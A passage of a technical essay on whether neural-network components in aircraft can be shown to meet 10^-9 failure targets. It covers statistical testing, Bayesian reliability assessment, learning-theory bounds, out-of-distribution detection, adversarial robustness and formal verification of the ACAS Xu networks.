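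The simulator's one advantage is that it records where it placed the runway, so it can mark every answer automatically. For a real image, a person or another instrument has to establish the right answer. If a person took one minute to check each approach, 3 billion approaches would take 5,700 years of continuous work, and the checker would make mistakes too. If the network steers the aircraft, recorded images are also less realistic, because each output would change the camera's next images in flight, but a recording stays the same whatever the network does.

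Fast testing can therefore support a claim of around 10^-4 per approach for a network that only detects the runway, if the recorded approaches are representative. A claim of 10^-9 would depend almost entirely on trust in the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their 1993 paper, Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini described the same change for software in general. They observed that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging the answers had then become more important than the number of tests.

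### Other evidence

Besides a program's test results, engineers know who wrote it, how carefully others checked it and how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to examine whether this knowledge could make up for the limits of testing. In this approach, an assessor judges how probable each failure rate is before the test, then uses the results to revise those probabilities.

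They began with an assessor who had no opinion and treated all failure rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor should give the system a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore 50 per cent. After a million hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the 90 million hours that a fleet might fly in its lifetime would be 1 in 91, or about 1 per cent.

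Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic. They show that an assessor who starts with strong beliefs can reach a strong conclusion, but that a short test contributes very little to it. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. For one plausible form of prior belief, the assessor must have put that chance at about 46 per cent before the test.

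The belief must therefore rest on other evidence, and a manufacturer might point to its development methods. If the same method has produced an ultra-reliable product in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, the probability of another success is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that all ten are known to have been ultra-reliable. Povyakalo and Strigini add that no scientific result links a particular set of development precautions to a particular failure rate.

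A mathematical proof can contain mistakes or start from a wrong description of the aircraft. Versions of a program written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli showed that measuring how often this happens takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program. Manufacturers of mechanical parts can improve a trusted design in small steps, but a small change to software may affect distant parts of the program.

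Littlewood and Strigini then considered all of this evidence together. A good development record would strengthen the assessor's belief before the test, and a test without failures would strengthen it further. They expected the combined result to be better than either alone but still far from what aircraft require. In their view, engineers who built a system that met the 10^-9 target would not know it until the system had been in service for a very long time.

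In their 2011 review, they found the basic conclusion still valid. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand, but they replied that the limit depends on the system, the evidence available about it and how much testing someone can afford. It therefore differs between a protection system with a few lines of code and an air traffic control network. They also regretted that, after twenty years, nobody had collected good data on how often recommended practices succeed, or how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

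Some defenders of DO-178C's predecessor had used the 1993 paper to argue that regulators were right not to demand a demonstration of 10^-9, because nobody could provide one. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this inference. They wanted assessors to state how much confidence the evidence justified in a flight-control system, even if it was limited, so that people could decide whether to accept the risk. Their argument is a convincing criticism of applying the 10^-9 figure to software, but it does not establish that the software is unsafe.

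### How much prior confidence is enough?

Few assessors could honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Bishop and colleagues therefore introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

Without any test results, worst-case reasoning can give a very pessimistic estimate. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a system's failure probability is no more than 10^-5 per demand. In the worst case, the system fails exactly that often if the assessor is right and on every demand if the assessor is wrong. If x is the doubt and y is the claimed limit, the overall probability of failure is x + y − xy. Here that is about 0.01, almost all of which comes from the 1 per cent doubt. To support 10^-9 in this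 way, the assessor's doubt would have to be smaller than one in a billion.

Test results help because a system that failed on every demand would soon reveal itself. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the effect for self-driving cars, and their formula also fits an aircraft system if each flight hour counts as one trial. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 10^-10 per hour, ten times better than the target, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is at most 10^-9. The least favourable assumption puts the 90 per cent exactly at 10^-10 and the remaining 10 per cent just above 10^-9, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After t hours without failure, the assessor's confidence is

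0.9 e^(−10^-10 t) / (0.9 e^(−10^-10 t) + 0.1 e^(−10^-9 t))

The confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 830 million hours. This is just over a quarter of the 3 billion hours from the zero-failure formula, but the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still take 277 years to fly 830 million hours. A more realistic test of 10,000 hours would raise the confidence from 90 per cent to 90.00008 per cent. An assessor who began 94 per cent sure would still need about 210 million hours to reach 95 per cent.

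The method is much more useful for less demanding targets. For a limit of 10^-4 per approach, an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the network is ten times better than required would need about 8,300 approaches without a failure, instead of 30,000. The result is also more informative than that of the zero-failure test. In the Bayesian calculation, 95 per cent is the probability that the system meets its limit, given the beliefs the assessor stated at the start. Zhao and colleagues point out that classical 95 per cent confidence, which the zero-failure test gives, only limits the chance that a bad system would pass.

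The conclusion then depends on whether the starting belief of 90 per cent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later proved free of dangerous faults. For cars, they expect much of the confidence to come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which may not need any learned functions. Assessors have no comparable record for a new neural network, so they would have little evidence for a starting belief of 90 per cent in a failure rate of 10^-10 per hour.

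### Doubts about the tests themselves

These calculations also assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) extends the conservative method to cases where the assessor doubts this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, given such doubts, a record without failures can lower confidence in the software instead of raising it.

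In one example, an assessor is 75 per cent sure that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every test without a failure increases confidence in the claim. If the assessor thinks that the results might be positively correlated, so that one success makes another more likely, confidence rises at first but eventually falls. It falls because a very long run of successes, though consistent with a reliable system, fits even better with tests that were all easy in the same way or a checking method that misses failures.

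If the software might contain no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. For an assessor who is 70 per cent sure that a program is perfect and gives a 10 per cent probability to positively correlated tests, Salako and Zhao's formula limits confidence to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5 per cent, however long the test continues. They consider perfection plausible for a simple reactor protection system, but not for self-driving software that relies on imperfect machine learning. Perfection is similarly implausible for a network that interprets camera images. If such a network passed hundreds of millions of simulated approaches without a mistake, engineers would have good reason to check whether the simulator was faulty.

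A manufacturer could fall back on a forecast for a limited period instead of claiming a failure rate for the whole life of a fleet. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general formula for the lowest justified probability that software will handle its next m demands correctly. Suppose an assessor begins 90 per cent sure that a system is practically perfect, and the system then completes a large number of flight hours without failure. The formula gives at least a 97.4 per cent chance that it will complete the same number again without failure. For a period a hundred times longer, that lower limit drops to 90.5 per cent, barely above the initial 90 per cent.

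A 2.6 per cent chance of failure over 26 million hours averages about 10^-9 per hour. Once the system had flown 26 million hours without failure, an assessor with that strong initial belief could therefore claim the target for the next 26 million. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take about nine years to fly that many hours, but the manufacturer would need permission to carry passengers long before then, on weaker evidence. The result also assumes that the trials are independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can change such results significantly.

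### The service record of airliners

Airliners have relied on certified flight software for decades and have flown far more hours with it than any manufacturer could test. Littlewood accepts that the safety records of recent civil aircraft confirmed the claims engineers made before the aircraft entered service. He takes this as evidence that competent engineers can judge reliability well, but adds that equally competent engineers misjudged the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996 because of a software error.

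The zero-failure formula can be used to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from a service record. If the flight-control software of one type of aircraft had contributed to no catastrophe in 300 million hours, its operators could claim a rate below 10^-8 per hour at 95 per cent confidence. They would need ten times as many hours to claim a rate below 10^-9. They could reach that total sooner by combining the records of several types, but the result would be an average, and one bad program could go unnoticed among many good ones.

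Such a record applies to software that has stayed the same and still does the same job. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Manufacturers also revise software during an aircraft's life, so one version may have flown far fewer hours than the aircraft type.

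Very little of this record applies to a new learned component. The old programs built up their hours on other tasks, and engineers developed them by methods that do not fully apply to neural networks. Even a network's own record becomes weaker evidence once the network is retrained. Zhao and colleagues assume that the failure rate changes to a new, unknown value when a component is thoroughly retrained or moved to another country. Their method can still use the old record if the assessor has grounds, from other evidence, to believe that the new version is no worse.

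Supporters of the present rules sometimes go further and argue that certified software has never caused an airliner to crash. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the hardest to reconcile with this claim. The aircraft's flight-control software included MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crews lost control, and all 346 people on the two aircraft died.

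The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were mistaken. They allowed it to act repeatedly on the reading of a single sensor and relied on the pilots to recognise the problem quickly. The failure conditions that rule 25.1309 limits can also arise from mistakes in the requirements, so by that standard the two accidents belong in the service record of certified flight software. People can still say that certified software has caused no crash if they count only departures from the requirements as software failures.

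The case also supports two of the doubts about evidence from tests and service. Earlier 737s had been flying for almost fifty years before the MAX entered service, but their record could not reveal a fault in a function they did not have. Engineers testing MCAS against its written requirements, even for a billion hours, would have marked the fatal behaviour as correct. For a learned component, training examples replace much of the written requirement, so a failure count that excluded errors in the requirements would leave out many of the component's most dangerous mistakes.

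## Does learning theory set a lowest possible error rate?

A neural network could have a failure probability below 10^-9 even if nobody could test it long enough to find out. Several results in learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can perform after fitting to examples, seem to rule out such a low probability. Some hold for every training method, so better engineering cannot overcome them. But they all rest on assumptions about the data, the sensors or the task that not every aircraft function fits.

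Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error as the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs in service. For a component whose answers are either right or wrong, this equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. They divide the error into three parts. The table gives an example in which a network gets 2.0 per cent of inputs wrong, the best network with the same structure would get 1.2 per cent wrong, and the best possible rule of any kind would get 0.5 per cent.

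| Part of the error | Size in the example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 0.8 per cent | Better training or more data |
| Approximation error | 0.7 per cent | A larger or different network |
| Bayes error | 0.5 per cent | A change in what the data record, such as another sensor |

### Bayes error

Bayes error exists because the same sensor input can come from different true situations. Suppose a network has to decide from a camera image whether a vehicle is standing on the runway. On one approach in 10,000, the fog is so thick that the image is the same uniform grey with or without a vehicle. A vehicle is there on one in 1,000 of those approaches. The network receives the same input each time, so it must give the same answer. Answering "clear" produces the fewest mistakes, but it is wrong on 10^-4 × 10^-3, or 10^-7, of all approaches, and more training cannot lower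 this figure.

If the most likely answer to an input x is right with probability p(x), even the best rule is wrong on x with probability 1 − p(x). The Bayes error is the average of 1 − p(x) over the inputs that occur in service.

Adding another sensor can change the lowest possible error rate. Suppose the aircraft also has a radar that detects 99 per cent of vehicles in fog and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of clear runways. The system could then follow any of three rules.

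| Rule in thick fog | Missed vehicles per approach | Needless go-arounds per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Always land | 10^-7 | None |
| Land unless the radar gives an alarm | 10^-9 | 10^-6 |
| Always go around | None | 10^-4 |

Using the radar makes missed vehicles a hundred times rarer, but it raises the total number of mistakes about tenfold, because false alarms are ten times as common as real vehicles. A designer who minimised total mistakes would therefore ignore the radar. Delseny and colleagues describe the same problem in cars. The usual training measures count a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as equal mistakes, although only the first is catastrophic. They discuss a proposal to weight each mistake by the harm it would cause. With such weights, the floor is the lowest possible expected harm, which is closer to what a safety assessment needs.

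The last row of the table shows that a lowest possible error rate need not set a lowest possible accident rate. A system that may decline to land can avoid every missed vehicle in the fog without a new sensor, if it has fuel and somewhere else to land. This is practical because the grey image is rare. If a grey vehicle on grey concrete looked exactly like an empty runway in good weather, the system could avoid the mistake only by going around on every normal approach. Bayes error is therefore hardest to avoid when a dangerous situation produces the same image as a common, safe one.

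Bensalem and colleagues also count disagreement over the correct answer as Bayes error, for example when two people label the same image differently. For a runway detector, better records can remove much of this error, because someone on the ground could establish whether a blurred shape was a vehicle even when people looking at the image disagree. Only another source of information can remove the error caused by the fog.

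Nobody can calculate the Bayes error of a real camera, because this would require the exact probability of every combination of image and situation. The error rate of any working system is an upper estimate, since the best possible rule does at least as well. If a pilot who saw only the camera images missed one vehicle in a million approaches, the lowest possible rate of missed vehicles for a system that landed as often would be at most one in a million. A lower estimate is much harder to obtain, because engineers would have to find identical images from different situations, and these may be as rare as the failures.

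An error rate per input also has to be converted to a rate per hour before anyone can compare it with the 10^-9 target. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car that misses one obstacle in 1,000. It would fail 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it might meet one obstacle a minute, but only 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it might meet one an hour. The same sensor can therefore meet an hourly limit in one setting and exceed it in another.

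### How large a sample a fixed network needs

The other two parts of the error can shrink, and a generalisation bound limits how large the total might still be. It states how far a model's true error can exceed the error that engineers measured on a sample. The best-known bound for a fixed model comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If engineers test the model on n independent examples, the probability that the measured and true error rates differ by e or more is at most 2 exp(−2ne²). To keep this probability below d, they need

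n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For a margin e of 10^-9 and a probability d of 10^-3, the logarithm is 7.6 and n is about 3.8 × 10^18. A fleet that made 1.5 million landings a year would take 2.5 trillion years to collect that many approaches.

For the same confidence, the zero-failure formula requires ln(1000) / 10^-9, or 6.9 × 10^9, approaches without a failure. This is about 550 million times fewer than the figure above, so that figure does not prove that 10^-9 is out of reach.

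The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true error rate, including 50 per cent, where the measured rate varies a great deal by chance. After n tosses of a coin, the measured share of heads typically differs from the true share by 0.5/√n, so reducing the typical difference to 10^-9 would take 2.5 × 10^17 tosses. A measured rate close to zero varies far less, which is why a test without failures can be so much shorter. Hoeffding's inequality does not take this into account, so it requires the same sample for an excellent network as for a coin toss.

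The enormous figure therefore comes from the inequality and has no bearing on how reliable a network can be. Other inequalities that take the number of observed failures into account remove almost all of the difference. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a runway detector fails on no more than 10^-4 of approaches, an engineer using Hoeffding's inequality would ask for about 180 million approaches, although 30,000 without a failure would be enough.

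Both formulas require engineers to choose the network before they see the test results. Suppose a company trains 1,000 networks, each with a true failure rate of exactly 10^-4, and tests all of them on 30,000 approaches. Each network has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, so about 50 will achieve one. If the company submits one of these and reports only that network's result, the claimed confidence is false.

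Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that evaluating several models on the test data can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control how they do it. Their report comes from the second joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft. If developers compare a known number of networks M, they can correct Hoeffding's formula by replacing 2/d with 2M/d. For 1,000 networks, this raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5, so the required sample roughly doubles.

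### Bounds that cover the choice of network

Training searches a far larger set of networks. If a network has a million parameters and a computer stores each in 32 bits, training chooses among 2^32,000,000 possible networks. The corrected logarithm is about 22 million, so the sample must be about three million times larger than for one fixed network. Engineers can apply such a bound to the training data, without a separate test, but the bound must then allow for every network that training might have chosen.

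Counting all possible settings exaggerates the problem, because many of them produce the same answers. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure now known as the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which a family of models can produce every possible combination of answers. A straight line, for example, can separate three suitably placed points on a page in every possible way, but it cannot do so for any set of four points, so its VC dimension is three. If a family can reproduce any answers on the training data, a perfect score on those data is no evidence that the model will do well on new ones.

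EASA reproduces one version of the bound in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024. For a VC dimension v, N training examples and a probability d that the bound fails, the gap between the true error and the training error is less than

√[(v ln(2N/v) + ln(1/d)) / N]

The table shows the results of this formula for two networks, with d set at 10^-3. The small one has two inner layers of 12 units each and 301 parameters, which Delseny and colleagues take as its VC dimension. For the larger one, they use a VC dimension of 100,000 as an example for deep learning.

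| VC dimension | Gap after 1 million examples | Examples for a gap of 10^-4 | Examples for a gap of 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 5 percentage points | 7 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 100,000 | 55 percentage points | 2 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^24 |

A million images would therefore guarantee almost nothing about the larger network. Even the small one, which could not interpret a camera image, would need hundreds of billions of examples to meet a target of 10^-4. Delseny and colleagues use a simplified formula and similarly find that a gap of 10^-5 at a VC dimension of 100,000 requires around 10^15 examples. They call the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice.

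EASA acknowledges, drawing on the first CoDANN report (2020), that the bounds for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, but it does not rule out using sharper bounds in future. Delseny and colleagues add that most of the older bounds fail to explain why deep networks work as well as they do. This is a good reason not to treat the figures in the table as estimates of performance. If a formula allows an error of 55 per cent and the network gets 1 per cent of new images wrong, the formula has left out something important about the network or the images.

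PAC-Bayes bounds, named after the phrase "probably approximately correct", include more of this information. Before training, engineers choose a probability distribution over possible parameter values. Training produces a second distribution, and a quantity K measures how far it has moved from the first. The bound applies to a network whose parameters are drawn at random from the second distribution. In a common version, the gap is at most

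√[(K + ln(2√N/d)) / (2N)]

If training has moved the distribution only a little, the bound can be small even for a network with millions of parameters. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to prove that a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups had an error of at most about 16 per cent. Its error on test images was about 3 per cent. This was a considerable advance, because earlier bounds for networks of that size were above 100 per cent, but a bound of 16 per cent is still far too high for aircraft. If K were 5,000, about the value in that experiment, a gap of 10^-4 would require 2.5 × 10^11 examples under the formula.

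VC theory also includes limits on how well any training method can do on the hardest tasks. Imagine 100,000 unusual scenes, each of which occurs on one approach in a million. In each scene the right decision is either to land or to go around, and the other scenes don't help to predict which. If a network is trained on a million recorded approaches, each scene has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from them. The network can only guess in the missing scenes, and on average half of its guesses will be wrong. The unusual scenes make up 10 per cent of approaches, so they add 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.5, or about 1.8 per cent, to the average error rate, whatever the training method.

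This limit applies to such a task only because the scenes have nothing in common. A network that has learned to avoid a tractor may well recognise a lorry too. The limit also falls as data accumulate. After 10 million approaches, the chance of having missed a given scene is below 1 in 20,000, and the average error is about two in a million. Whether runway images resemble this task depends on how many unrelated exceptions they contain. That number is unknown, and Koopman's heavy-tail argument also concerns it.

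Engineers don't need a bound that holds for every possible network if they test the finished one on separate data. EASA recommends this in the meantime, and notes that the resulting bound does not depend on the model's complexity but requires a large test set in addition to the training data. The sample size needed then depends on the target error rate and the number of failures, as it does for any other program.

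### When service differs from the data

All of these bounds assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. Cima and colleagues say that any guarantee requires inputs in flight to fit the distribution that developers identified from the requirements. If the distribution shifts, the assumption fails, and no amount of training data alone can restore it.

Suppose a certain pattern of glare appears in none of the recorded approaches. The glare could come from wet concrete, on which the aircraft can safely land, or from a metal object on the runway. The training data would be the same in both cases, and so would the network trained on it. The network would therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Engineers could not tell from the data which case was real, so any guarantee about the glare must come from another source, such as knowledge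 of optics or a second sensor.

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and his colleagues published a general bound on error when conditions in service differ from those in training. The error in service is at most the error under training conditions plus two terms. The first measures how differently the two sets of inputs are distributed, as far as the models in question can distinguish them. The second is the lowest combined error that any single model of the family could achieve under both conditions. Engineers can estimate the first term from unlabelled images, but the second depends on the correct answers in service, which they may not have. Ben-David and his co-authors also proved that learning may be impossible if only one of these terms is small.

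The results still allow guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions. Suppose the correct answer for each image stays the same, and engineers know that the probability of any set of images differs by at most s between testing and service. The error rate can then rise by at most s. This helps very little with a target of 10^-9, because engineers would have to know the frequency of every kind of condition to within a billionth.

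A more useful assumption is that no image is more than ten times as common in service as it was in testing. The error rate in service is then at most ten times the tested rate, so a network that failed on 10^-5 of test approaches would fail on no more than 10^-4 in service. Engineers could make the assumption more plausible by including many difficult approaches in the test. But if the test left out a condition that occurs in service, the assumption is false, and a larger multiple wouldn't help because the condition's frequency in the test was zero.

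### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If engineers cannot rule out unfamiliar conditions, they might try to detect them. EASA's concept paper describes a function that estimates the probability that data belong to the intended distribution, which must be high for data that belong and low for data that do not. One advantage is that developers can check the function with unlabelled images.

But developers cannot collect a representative sample of everything they have failed to foresee. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify all possible backgrounds in images. If a detector rejects all 3,000 unfamiliar images in a test, the zero-failure formula supports a detection rate of at least 99.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for the mixture of images in that test. A detector that recognises snow and sandstorms may still accept an image in which a damaged lens has shifted the runway slightly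 to one side.

Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in several general settings, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. One reason is overlap, where an unfamiliar situation produces an image that also occurs in normal service, as with the grey vehicle on grey concrete. A detector must then accept both situations or reject both, and more training cannot help, just as it cannot remove Bayes error. Another reason is that the detector learns only from familiar data, while unfamiliar inputs could lie anywhere outside that data.

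Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable under certain restrictions on which unfamiliar inputs can occur, so their results do not show that it must fail in an aircraft. An engineer might be able to justify such a restriction more easily for airspeed and altitude, where physics limits the possible values, than for camera images. Delseny and colleagues describe monitors that measure how far inputs have moved from the training data, or look for unusual patterns of activity inside the network. In their view, both methods are still being researched and nobody can guarantee their reliability.

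### Accuracy and robustness

Networks can also fail on images that look almost identical to familiar ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues showed that, for some tasks, accuracy on ordinary inputs conflicts with robustness, the ability to keep giving the right answer after such changes.

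The argument uses an artificial task in which each input contains one strong clue and many faint ones. The strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time, and small changes cannot reverse it. Suppose each of 10,000 faint clues averages 0.03 for one answer and −0.03 for the other, with random variation of about 1. A single faint clue is almost worthless, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can reverse that average by moving each clue by only 0.06.

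Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with 99 per cent accuracy on this task is right at most 19 per cent of the time under such an attack. A model that used only the strong clue would be right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack, so the designer has to give up some accuracy to gain robustness. Designers of a runway detector might face a similar choice if its last fraction of a per cent of accuracy came from faint patterns in the concrete's texture instead of the runway's outline.

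However, the proof applies to this task, and other tasks may not have the same structure. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 by measuring several standard image collections. They found that the distance between images of different classes was more than twice the size of the usual adversarial changes. When that is true, a rule that gives each image the same label as its nearest correctly labelled neighbour can be both accurate and robust on those images. They therefore attributed the conflict between accuracy and robustness seen in practice to the training methods.

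Their reply shows that a suitable rule exists for the images they measured, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples, or that it would work equally well on new images. The argument also fails where classes overlap. If fog makes an empty runway and an occupied one look nearly the same, no rule can classify both correctly while ignoring small differences between images.

### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

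In 2019, Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved the stronger claim that, for certain kinds of data, every model must either make many mistakes or have adversarial examples close to most of its inputs. Such proofs use the geometry of spaces with many dimensions, in which an image with a million pixels is a single point with a million coordinates.

A simple version assumes that each of an image's million pixels varies independently around its average, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Most images lie about 1,000σ from the average image, because distances grow with the square root of the number of pixels. Suppose a network gives the wrong answer to one image in a billion. A theorem about bell curves shows that at least half of all images lie within about 6σ of one that the network gets wrong. A change of 6σ spread evenly over the million pixels alters each by about 0.006σ, which nobody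 would notice.

Even in this unfavourable case, the network fails on only one image in a billion. The theorem concerns the distance to the nearest mistake, and a mistake can be close without being common. To reach it, someone has to change all the pixels in just the right combination. If the mistakes lie beyond a flat boundary, a random change of the same total size moves the image about 0.006σ towards that boundary instead of 6σ. Rain, dirt and electronic noise are not random in this sense, but they are not designed to exploit the network's weaknesses either. The proofs therefore matter more for protection against deliberate attack, such as a pattern painted beside a runway, than for the rate of accidental failures.

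The assumption that pixels are independent is also unrealistic, because such an image would look like the static on an untuned television. In real images of a runway, neighbouring pixels are closely related, and much of the variation comes from a limited number of quantities, such as the aircraft's position, the light and the weather. If 20 independent quantities of equal importance determined the whole image, a typical image would lie about 4.5σ from the average. The guaranteed mistake within 6σ could then be further from a typical image than the average image is, so the change might not be small.

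Shafahi and colleagues' bound becomes weaker as the images of a class become more concentrated. Another reason for doubt is that pilots still recognise a runway after changes too small for them to see, so at least one way of interpreting these images must be insensitive to such changes. Practical attacks often succeed against existing networks, sometimes by producing images that no camera would record in normal use. The theorem can explain those successes only if its assumptions hold for the images used.

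### What the theorems leave open

Only Bayes error sets a lowest possible error rate, and that rate is specific to the given sensors and service. The sampling bounds limit what engineers can conclude from a set of examples. The results on distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs rule out guarantees that hold in every possible environment, but a particular network may still perform well in the environment where it flies. The proofs about adversarial examples would set a limit for an aircraft only if its images had the geometry the proofs assume and someone could make the necessary changes to them.

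Bensalem and colleagues nevertheless consider ultra-high reliability unlikely for machine-learning models, because complete specifications are lacking, the learning process is complex and people easily find failures in existing networks. These are good reasons to be sceptical of a network that interprets camera images, but they are judgements from experience, and a better network could overturn them.

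The case is different when engineers can list every input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied simplified collision-avoidance systems in which a large table gives the correct advice for each combination of values, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The full tables are too large for present aircraft computers, so a neural network stores most of the information in compressed form. The researchers compared the network's answer with every entry in the simplified tables. In their best designs, the network was right for at least 97 per cent of entries, and a smaller table supplied the correct answers for the rest.

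The combined system gives the right advice at every point in the table, so it needs no generalisation bound for those points. Measurements in flight usually fall between the points, and the guarantee covers them only if the system rounds each measurement to a listed value or engineers prove that the advice stays correct between points. Bayes error can also remain. If two encounters produce the same measurements but require opposite turns, the system will give the same advice in both, which is wrong in at least one of them.

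## Can mathematical proof take the place of testing?

A test shows only how a system behaved on the inputs that engineers tried, but a proof can cover every input in a stated range. If engineers prove that a network never gives a dangerous answer within that range, the probability of that answer is zero there, however often each input occurs in service. They don't need 3 billion hours of testing or a sample that matches flight conditions. A convincing proof could also justify some confidence that a component has no faults at all, which helps in designs that pair it with another component. Collision avoidance suits this approach because the inputs are a few numbers and engineers can write down some of the right answers.

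### The ACAS Xu networks

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. Its intended replacement, ACAS X, should give fewer false alerts. One version, ACAS Xu, is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise a turn. To design the system, engineers build a probabilistic model of how encounters may develop. A computer then calculates a score for each possible piece of advice in each situation, and the system gives the advice with the highest score.

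The full table of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Christensen and colleagues report that even a horizontal table reduced about 180-fold exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. So developers compress the table into neural networks, which may give the wrong advice in some situations.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 such networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. Each had 300 units and based its advice on the speeds and courses of the two aircraft. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle.

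### How a solver proves a property

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on and is "active". If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero and is "inactive". In either state, its output follows a linear formula, so a solver can split the problem into cases and look for a counterexample in each.

Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1. Unit A outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, unit B does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.

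| Unit A | Unit B | Values of x in this case | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all the infinitely many values of x. But the number of cases doubles with each unit, from four for two units to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, for 300 units.

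Reluplex avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities. At first it allows a unit's output not to match its input, then corrects the mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Some splits may be necessary to guarantee that the search ends, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which concerns networks for images. In the ACAS Xu experiments, the solver could ignore many units.

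In the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle whose answers are quick to check. The reason is that the units can carry out logic. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, a network can calculate

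1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and otherwise equals 0. A large network can combine thousands of such conditions and use further units to force each input close to 0 or 1. Finding an input that satisfies them all then amounts to solving a logic puzzle. Nobody knows a method that solves every such puzzle without exponential growth in the time required.

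A network trained to avoid collisions may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle. NP-completeness therefore limits which properties engineers can expect to prove as networks grow, but not how reliable a network can be.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, of which α,β-CROWN came first. Tools earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

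The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The competition also included image classifiers with up to 19 convolutional layers and two vision transformers, a more complicated design that the proposers had cut down to two and three layers. The tools could not necessarily verify every network included, but an older method could already prove the property of the 19-layer network for some images, which its proposers removed before submitting it. Verifiers can therefore prove some properties of networks that size, at least when developers have used the verification method during training, as they had here.

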